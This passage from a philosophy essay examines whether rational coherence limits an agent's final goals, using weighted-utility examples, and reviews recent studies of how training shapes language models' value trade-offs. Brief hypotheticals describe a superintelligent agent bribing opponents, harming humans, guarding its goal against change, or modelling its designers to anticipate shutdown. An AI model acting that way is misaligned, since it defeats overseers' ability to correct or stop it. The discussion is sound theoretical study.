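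Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. On the usual view, it might work out that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why it could have these thoughts but not the thought that some things are more important than winning at Go. If it can look for better means outside the game, they see no principled reason why it couldn't also question the end.

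Dung replies that the program could question its goal and still have no motive to change it, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. His example is a football player who wants his team to win and has no motive to change that goal, because he might then join the other team. Dung grants that people seem to revise their final goals. He suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise, or that humans and AI systems may differ in this respect.

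This reply might seem weaker when an agent's ends conflict, but those ends can still agree in opposing a change. Suppose an agent with ends A and B learns that two other agents share an end C, which scores S at 10 and the other options at 0. If it counted C once for each of them, the range method would give these totals:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own ends | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
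| The other two agents' ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The agent would then choose S. But P is 10 points better than S for A and just as good for B, so the agent prefers P to S whatever positive weights it gives its own ends. Even if it doesn't know how to choose between P and Q, it has a reason not to include C in its merged goal. It could still help the other two agents in return for something that serves A or B, but it would then be treating their end as a means to its own.

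### Counting ends or only predicting them

Müller and Cannon are probably right that a very intelligent agent could understand other agents' ends, but Petersen needs the stronger claim that it must count them. Understanding those ends does affect the agent's own goal when that goal refers to them. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, discusses Bostrom's example of a machine whose final goal is to realize the values someone has described in a sealed envelope. This machine should learn as much as it can about what that person wants. A machine whose goal is to make objects of a certain kind can learn just as much about its designers and use that knowledge only to predict when they will try to switch it off.

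The backward step in Petersen's argument is therefore much weaker than the forward one. A paperclip maximizer has a reason to make its successors loyal, because it will get more paperclips if they keep its goal. It won't get more by adopting its predecessors' different goals. A daughter may know that her parents raised her to take over the farm, and she may weigh their wishes because she loves them, but she isn't incoherent if she becomes a dentist instead.

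Petersen makes a similar point in his 2020 paper. He says that evolution shaped humans to reproduce by making them enjoy eating, sex and caring for children, but he denies that this makes reproduction "our one true final goal". Someone who knows how evolution shaped her can use contraception without contradicting herself. Designers, unlike evolution, have intentions, but it is hard to see why that would make it incoherent to ignore the designers.

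Blurry boundaries between agents don't show that impartiality extends to other agents' ends, either. Noon and midnight are different even though no sharp line separates day from night. Petersen's picture of successors and predecessors also comes from Bostrom, who suggests grouping software agents by shared values instead of by bodies or memories. On that approach, a designer whose values differ from the machine's belongs to a different group, even if she built it.

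Petersen's best answer is that a machine still working out its goal has no settled values by which to group it. That is fair, but an agent can be undecided about some things without being undecided about everything. An agent whose weight on A is open between 1/3 and 2/3 hasn't settled its merged goal, but C is still no part of that goal. Hortense's problem doesn't extend to separate agents either, because she has to deal with both her plan and her wish to cancel it. Two chess players can each know that the other wants to win without wanting the other to win.

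His later paper is more consistent with this criticism than the earlier one. There he calls his 2016 argument the best comfort he could find, but "pretty cold" comfort. He says no agent could seek coherence purely for its own sake, because coherence has to satisfy aims the agent already has, such as getting food or seeing images of paperclips. He therefore asks designers to build in many simple aims, such as rewards for smiles, laughter, contented sighs and other signs of happiness, in the hope that the machine will work out what lies behind them. He admits that the right mixture would be hard to find and that the first mistake might be the last. If concern for others has to come from the mixture, an agent without that mixture could be just as coherent.

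### Weighing one agent's ends against another's

Suppose that coherence did require an agent to count everyone's ends. It would still need to weigh them against one another. Petersen raises this problem for a single person with a story about Howard Raiffa, an expert on decision theory who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored and weighed ten objectives, then tried living with their decision for a week before making it official. Petersen simplifies the choice with three invented sets of scores:

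| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Columbia has the higher total, 20 to 19, but Harvard is better on two of the three objectives. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins 69 to 61. Petersen doubts that the choice of weights is entirely arbitrary, because people worry about such choices as if some answers were better than others. He suggests that a more complex end, such as happiness, lies behind the simpler ones. This is plausible for Raiffa, whose objectives all concerned his own life, but much less plausible for the aims of Raiffa, Caligula and a paperclip maximizer taken together.

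Different agents would also have to agree on a rule. If two agents both count ends A and B, but one uses the range method and the other the variance method, the first will want P and the second Q, even though both methods treat the agents symmetrically.

An agent could also count others' ends but give them hardly any weight. Without any weight on B, the agent with end A would rank P and R equally. If it gave B a millionth of A's weight, it would choose P over R but still wouldn't choose Q. Fairness may require equal weights for different people, but that is a moral requirement that doesn't follow from coherence alone. If coherence did require every agent to give everyone's ends substantial weight, it would rule out single-minded paperclip maximizers, even if it didn't fix the exact weights.

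Petersen's blurry boundaries between agents make equal weights harder to define. Suppose the agent with end B makes a copy of itself. As with the birds and the plants, the range method then selects Q if the copy counts separately and P if it doesn't. On Petersen's view, there may be no fact about whether the original and the copy are one agent or two, so there may be no fact about which option impartiality favors. Counting each distinct goal once would avoid this problem, but a goal shared by billions of people would then get no more weight than one person's wish to count blades of grass.

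## Whether the remaining freedom supports the orthogonality thesis

Suppose reason doesn't determine the weights, so an agent with ends A and B may give A any weight between 0 and 1. This still doesn't let the agent have just any goal. Weighted sums of A and B produce only four of the 24 ways to rank P, Q, R and S without ties, and none of the four puts R or S first.

### How far weights can move a goal

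The Pareto condition excludes 19 of the 24 possible orders, because it requires P to rank above both R and S, and Q above S. Weighted sums produce four of the remaining five. They can't produce the fifth, P, Q, S, R, because ranking P above Q requires a weight above 4/9 and ranking S above R requires a weight below 1/6. Bargaining between the two ends doesn't widen the choice much, since the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are also P, Q or a lottery between them.

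The restriction is more severe when there are more options. A utility function for 1,000 options has 1,000 numbers, of which 998 are free once the arbitrary zero and unit are fixed. An agent with two ends can choose only one number, the weight on A, and changing it moves the merged goal along a single line in a space of 998 dimensions. An agent with ten ends can choose nine numbers.

The content of the ends also limits the merged goal. If an agent wants only to preserve the wetland and house the town, two outcomes that differ only in their number of paperclips are equally good by both ends. By the Pareto condition, they are equally good by the merged goal, so no choice of weights will make this agent want paperclips. The last step of the argument, from arbitrary weights to the conclusion that rationality doesn't limit an agent's final goals, is therefore invalid.

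Giving the agent more ends can remove the limit. If it has four ends, each favoring a different option and indifferent among the other three, weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 can produce any of the 24 orders, depending on which end gets which weight. But this assumes that an agent could have each of those ends, including one that favors only S, which is most of what the orthogonality thesis claims.

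Armstrong uses merging in a similar way when he argues that people could give a human-level AI almost any goal. He suggests combining agents with different goals into one program that negotiates a joint objective, and he expects no loss of intelligence, because committees of two can work well together. But he also describes ways to create new ends, such as building an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to frustrate another agent's plans. Because S has the lowest total, an anti-agent opposed to the plain sum of A and B would put S first, which reweighting A and B could never do.

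### One rule with different ends

A proof that there is only one rational way to merge ends wouldn't refute the thesis either. Suppose reason required the range method, so that every agent with only ends A and B had to choose P. Now replace A with end C, which scores S at 10 and the other options at 0:

| Option | Total with ends A and B | Total with ends C and B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.2 | 0.2 |
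| Q | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| R | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| S | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The same rule now selects S, which previously ranked last. The variance method also selects S, by 2.83 to 2.60. Nash's rule, with the disagreement point at (0, 0), gives S the 62.5 percent chance that it previously gave P.

Any rule that satisfies the Pareto condition leaves every end available as a merged goal. If all of an agent's ends rank the options and lotteries in the same way, the merged goal has to rank them that way too. So for each end that an agent could have, some possible agent has a merged goal with exactly that ranking, however many acceptable rules there are. Only a restriction on the ends themselves could rule a goal out. Petersen's argument would restrict them by bringing in the ends of other agents, but it depends on much more than a unique way to merge the ends an agent already has.

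A unique way to combine conflicting ends would still make agents easier to predict. Anyone who knew an agent's ends and options could work out its merged goal without knowing how much weight the agent gives each end.

### Agents with one end

The argument from conflicting ends doesn't apply to an agent with a single end, because it has nothing to combine. All of Bostrom's odd examples are agents of this kind, including one that calculates the digits of pi forever, so the argument can't explain why they are possible.

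Armstrong argues directly that an AI could have any goal. He begins with AIXI, a theoretical design for an agent with unlimited computing power, which works with any utility function. He then imagines asking an agent like AIXI to design an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the agent could do this for every goal, then an AI with any goal is possible. The agent might not always succeed, but the argument doesn't depend on how an agent weighs its ends.

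It may be true of most agents anyone will build that they have several ends, but to refute a claim about possibility it would have to be true of every agent that could exist. An agent with two ends can also come very close to having one. If it gives A a weight of 0.999 in the four-option example, B matters only for breaking the tie between P and R, which then differ by just 0.002 in utility. Bostrom points out that an agent may have reason to discard part of its utility function if storing or processing that part takes too many resources relative to the chance that it will ever matter. If keeping B lowered this agent's utility by more than 0.002, it would do better to drop B and pursue A alone.

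### Reasons that consistency leaves out

The argument's fourth premise is that no other rational consideration selects one merged ranking. This doesn't follow from the fact that consistency permits many rankings. Two accounts of a crime can both be consistent even though the evidence supports only one. Similarly, there might be a good reason to give the wetland more weight than the town, and an agent that weighed them differently might be missing that reason.

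To rule this out, a defender of the argument needs separate grounds for thinking that there are no substantive reasons of this kind. Hume's view that basic desires can't be unreasonable would provide them. But if that view is right, wanting only paperclips is no less reasonable than wanting anything else, and there is no need to discuss conflicting ends.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on the fourth premise. Suppose reason required a weight of 2/3 on A, and that believing this would motivate an agent to adopt that weight. Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, and all three apply here. The agent might have another desire strong enough to override the new motive. It might be extremely intelligent yet never form the belief. Or its mind might be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire.

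### The argument as a defense

Armstrong distinguishes two ways to deny the thesis for superintelligences that people might build. Incompleteness is the claim that none of them could have certain goals. Convergence is the stronger claim that they would all have one of a small set of goals. The freedom to weight conflicting ends differently doesn't answer incompleteness, because the missing goals might not be mixtures of any ends that these systems could have. It answers convergence better, at least when the argument for convergence relies only on coherence.

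The philosopher Michael Smith argued in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* that there are reasons for action only if all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires, and that we can have some confidence that they would. A fully rational agent, in his sense, has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that form a coherent and unified set.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, objects that reflection won't make everyone prefer chocolate to vanilla. Smith had answered that a taste is part of a person's circumstances, so a beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar. Sobel replies that this doesn't work for what Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he liked it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be.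 Smith's convergence would require all rational agents to agree on which of their preferences are tastes and to share all their ideals, including personal ones such as wanting to dress fashionably even when one doesn't care how one looks.

The same distinction applies to weights. Suppose one agent gives A a weight of 2/3 and another gives it 1/3. If they treat their weights as tastes, they can agree that an agent should choose P if its weight is 2/3 and Q if its weight is 1/3. They then agree about what each has reason to do but still want different outcomes. If they treat their weights as ideals, each wants to act on its current weight even in circumstances where it would have the other's, so they also disagree about what each has reason to do.

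Smith has since abandoned his original route, calling it "a dead end" in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). He explains that he had made convergence a separate requirement because people can want very different things without any apparent lack of coherence or unity. He still thinks every reflective agent is subject to moral requirements, but he now tries to derive them from what it is to be an agent.

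The case of conflicting ends adds to Sobel's criticism. People who expect convergence can often blame a disagreement on ignorance or different starting points. But the agents with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 can have the same ends, beliefs and options, and both satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions. They are therefore a counterexample to the claim that those conditions make goals converge.

The defense is weaker against someone who thinks coherence requires more. If coherence required the range method, both agents would have to choose P. The freedom to choose weights would then no longer help a defender of the thesis, who would have to point to agents with different ends, such as one with A and B and another with C and B. The defense also does not work against someone who expects goals to converge because of substantive reasons, competition or similar training.

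The two agents also agree about many things, and both could choose the compromise plan T if it were available. So although the counterexample refutes the claim that coherence produces complete agreement, agents that share their ends may still make many of the same choices.

### Small differences near a threshold

Agents with almost identical weights can also make very different choices. P beats Q when A's weight is above 4/9, or about 0.444:

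| A's weight | P's total | Q's total | Choice | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 5.52 | 5.60 | Q | 0 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 5.60 | 5.50 | P | 10 | 2 |

A difference of 0.01 in the weight determines whether A gets everything or nothing. Yet each agent considers the other's choice almost as good as its own. The first would lose 0.08 by choosing P, and the second would lose 0.10 by choosing Q. The switch matters far more to someone who cares about only one of the ends, such as a resident who needs a house.

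Not every merged goal is this sensitive. Suppose an agent divides 100 hectares between the town and the wetland. If each end's score is its number of hectares, the agent gives the town no land when the town's weight is 0.49 and all 100 hectares when it is 0.51. If each score is the square root of the number of hectares, the town's best share is *w*² / (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²), where *w* is its weight. The same two weights give the town 48 and 52 hectares. The choice jumps in the first case because each extra hectare is worth as much as the last. It jumps in the four-option example because there is no good compromise.

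For someone designing an agent, a small error in a weight may matter less than a missing end. Suppose a designer wants end A to have a weight of 0.45. If the agent gives it 0.44, it chooses Q, which is 0.10 worse by her standards. If the agent lacks end B, it might choose R, which is 1.10 worse. Large errors in the weights can also lead to bad choices, but Bostrom's sand counter and paperclip maximizer are alarming because they lack human ends altogether.

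### What sets the weights in trained systems

To argue that strange goals are likely, and not merely possible, we need to know how agents come to have their ends and weights. Reason permits every weight, but that doesn't make every weight equally likely, let alone every goal. Tarsney represents complete ignorance about an agent's final goals by drawing its utility function at random, treating all outcomes alike and ruling out no utility function. In the four-option example, each option would then have the same chance of being best. But if we know that the agent has ends A and B, and we consider all weights equally likely on the original scales, P is best with probability 5/9 and Q with probability 4/9, while R and S are never best.

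Studies of language models, the systems behind chatbots, give some evidence about where the weights given to conflicting ends come from. This evidence concerns what particular training methods tend to produce, so it bears on which goals are likely but has little bearing on which are possible. Even if every existing model resolved conflicts in the same way, someone might still be able to build one that didn't. And if they all differed, it wouldn't follow that a superintelligence could have almost any goal.

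Developers often write down principles for their models without saying exactly how to weigh them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as making a story about teenage shoplifters exciting or including a moral lesson. They gave the requests to twelve models from four companies and found substantial disagreement across most of the models in more than 70,000 cases. Claude models tended to favor ethical responsibility, Gemini to favor emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to favor efficiency.

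Five of the twelve were OpenAI models, which share one published specification. Three models, including one of the five, judged compliance by majority vote. They found that all five complied with the specification on 76 percent of a random sample of the requests, and on 18 percent of the requests where the five disagreed strongly. The judges agreed only moderately about what the specification required. The requests were designed to be difficult, so these numbers don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, but they suggest that a shared list of principles can leave much of how those principles are weighed to other influences.

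*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimated such weights directly. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The prompt gives the model the expert's rating of the cake out of five stars, and the model picks one of eight things she might say, such as "not amazing". The researchers used many such choices to infer how much weight the model gave to being informative, to making the listener feel good, and to how the speaker comes across.

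To see how training affects these weights, they trained eight versions, combining two small open models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The feedback pushed them in the expected directions, but the starting model seemed to matter more, and the two models didn't end up with the same weights. Both had already been trained to follow instructions, so the starting model's apparent influence fits *Value Drifts* (2025), which found that training on example answers largely sets a model's values. Later training on commonly used comparisons between better and worse answers changed those values little, although comparisons with a sharper contrast in values could override them.

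Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three models on survey questions that two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, usually answer differently. They used five sequences of training methods and eleven mixtures of answers, ranging from entirely one group's to entirely the other's. On questions that the training covered, all five sequences made the models favor the majority's answers more strongly than the data did. A second round of training on balanced example answers could remove a preference, but with some other sequences, no mixture of opinions in the last stage could do so.

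These results also bear on whether more capable systems tend to have particular priorities. The models' performance on eight tests of general ability did not vary systematically with the mixture of opinions, so opposite priorities could go with similar ability. This is modest support for the likelihood claim, since the models were small and the conflicts were between survey answers, not final ends. Murthy and colleagues found a hint that ability and priorities are connected in larger models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Versions that reasoned before answering put more weight on appearing informative rather than kind, by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. But more reasoning had no clear further effect, and some of the versions were different models with different training. When the researchers told the models to make people feel good, a little reasoning made them pursue that aim more strongly,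 so reasoning didn't consistently favor honesty.

The prompt can change a model's priorities without further training. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,440 questions built from twelve pairs of conflicting values. They asked each question neutrally and from the perspective of someone on either side, and another model scored the answers. In 93 of 100 combinations of a model and a value, the answers expressed the value most strongly when the assigned role favored it and least when the role opposed it. When they told two of the models to treat a single value as supreme, that value came first in all 20 cases.

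It is hard to tell from this whether the prompts changed the models' ends or the models had a stable end of doing what the user asked. All ten models also gave security a higher priority and pleasure a lower one when the prompt demanded an immediate choice with high stakes. These shared tendencies could come from training on similar human writing rather than from intelligent systems converging on the same goals.
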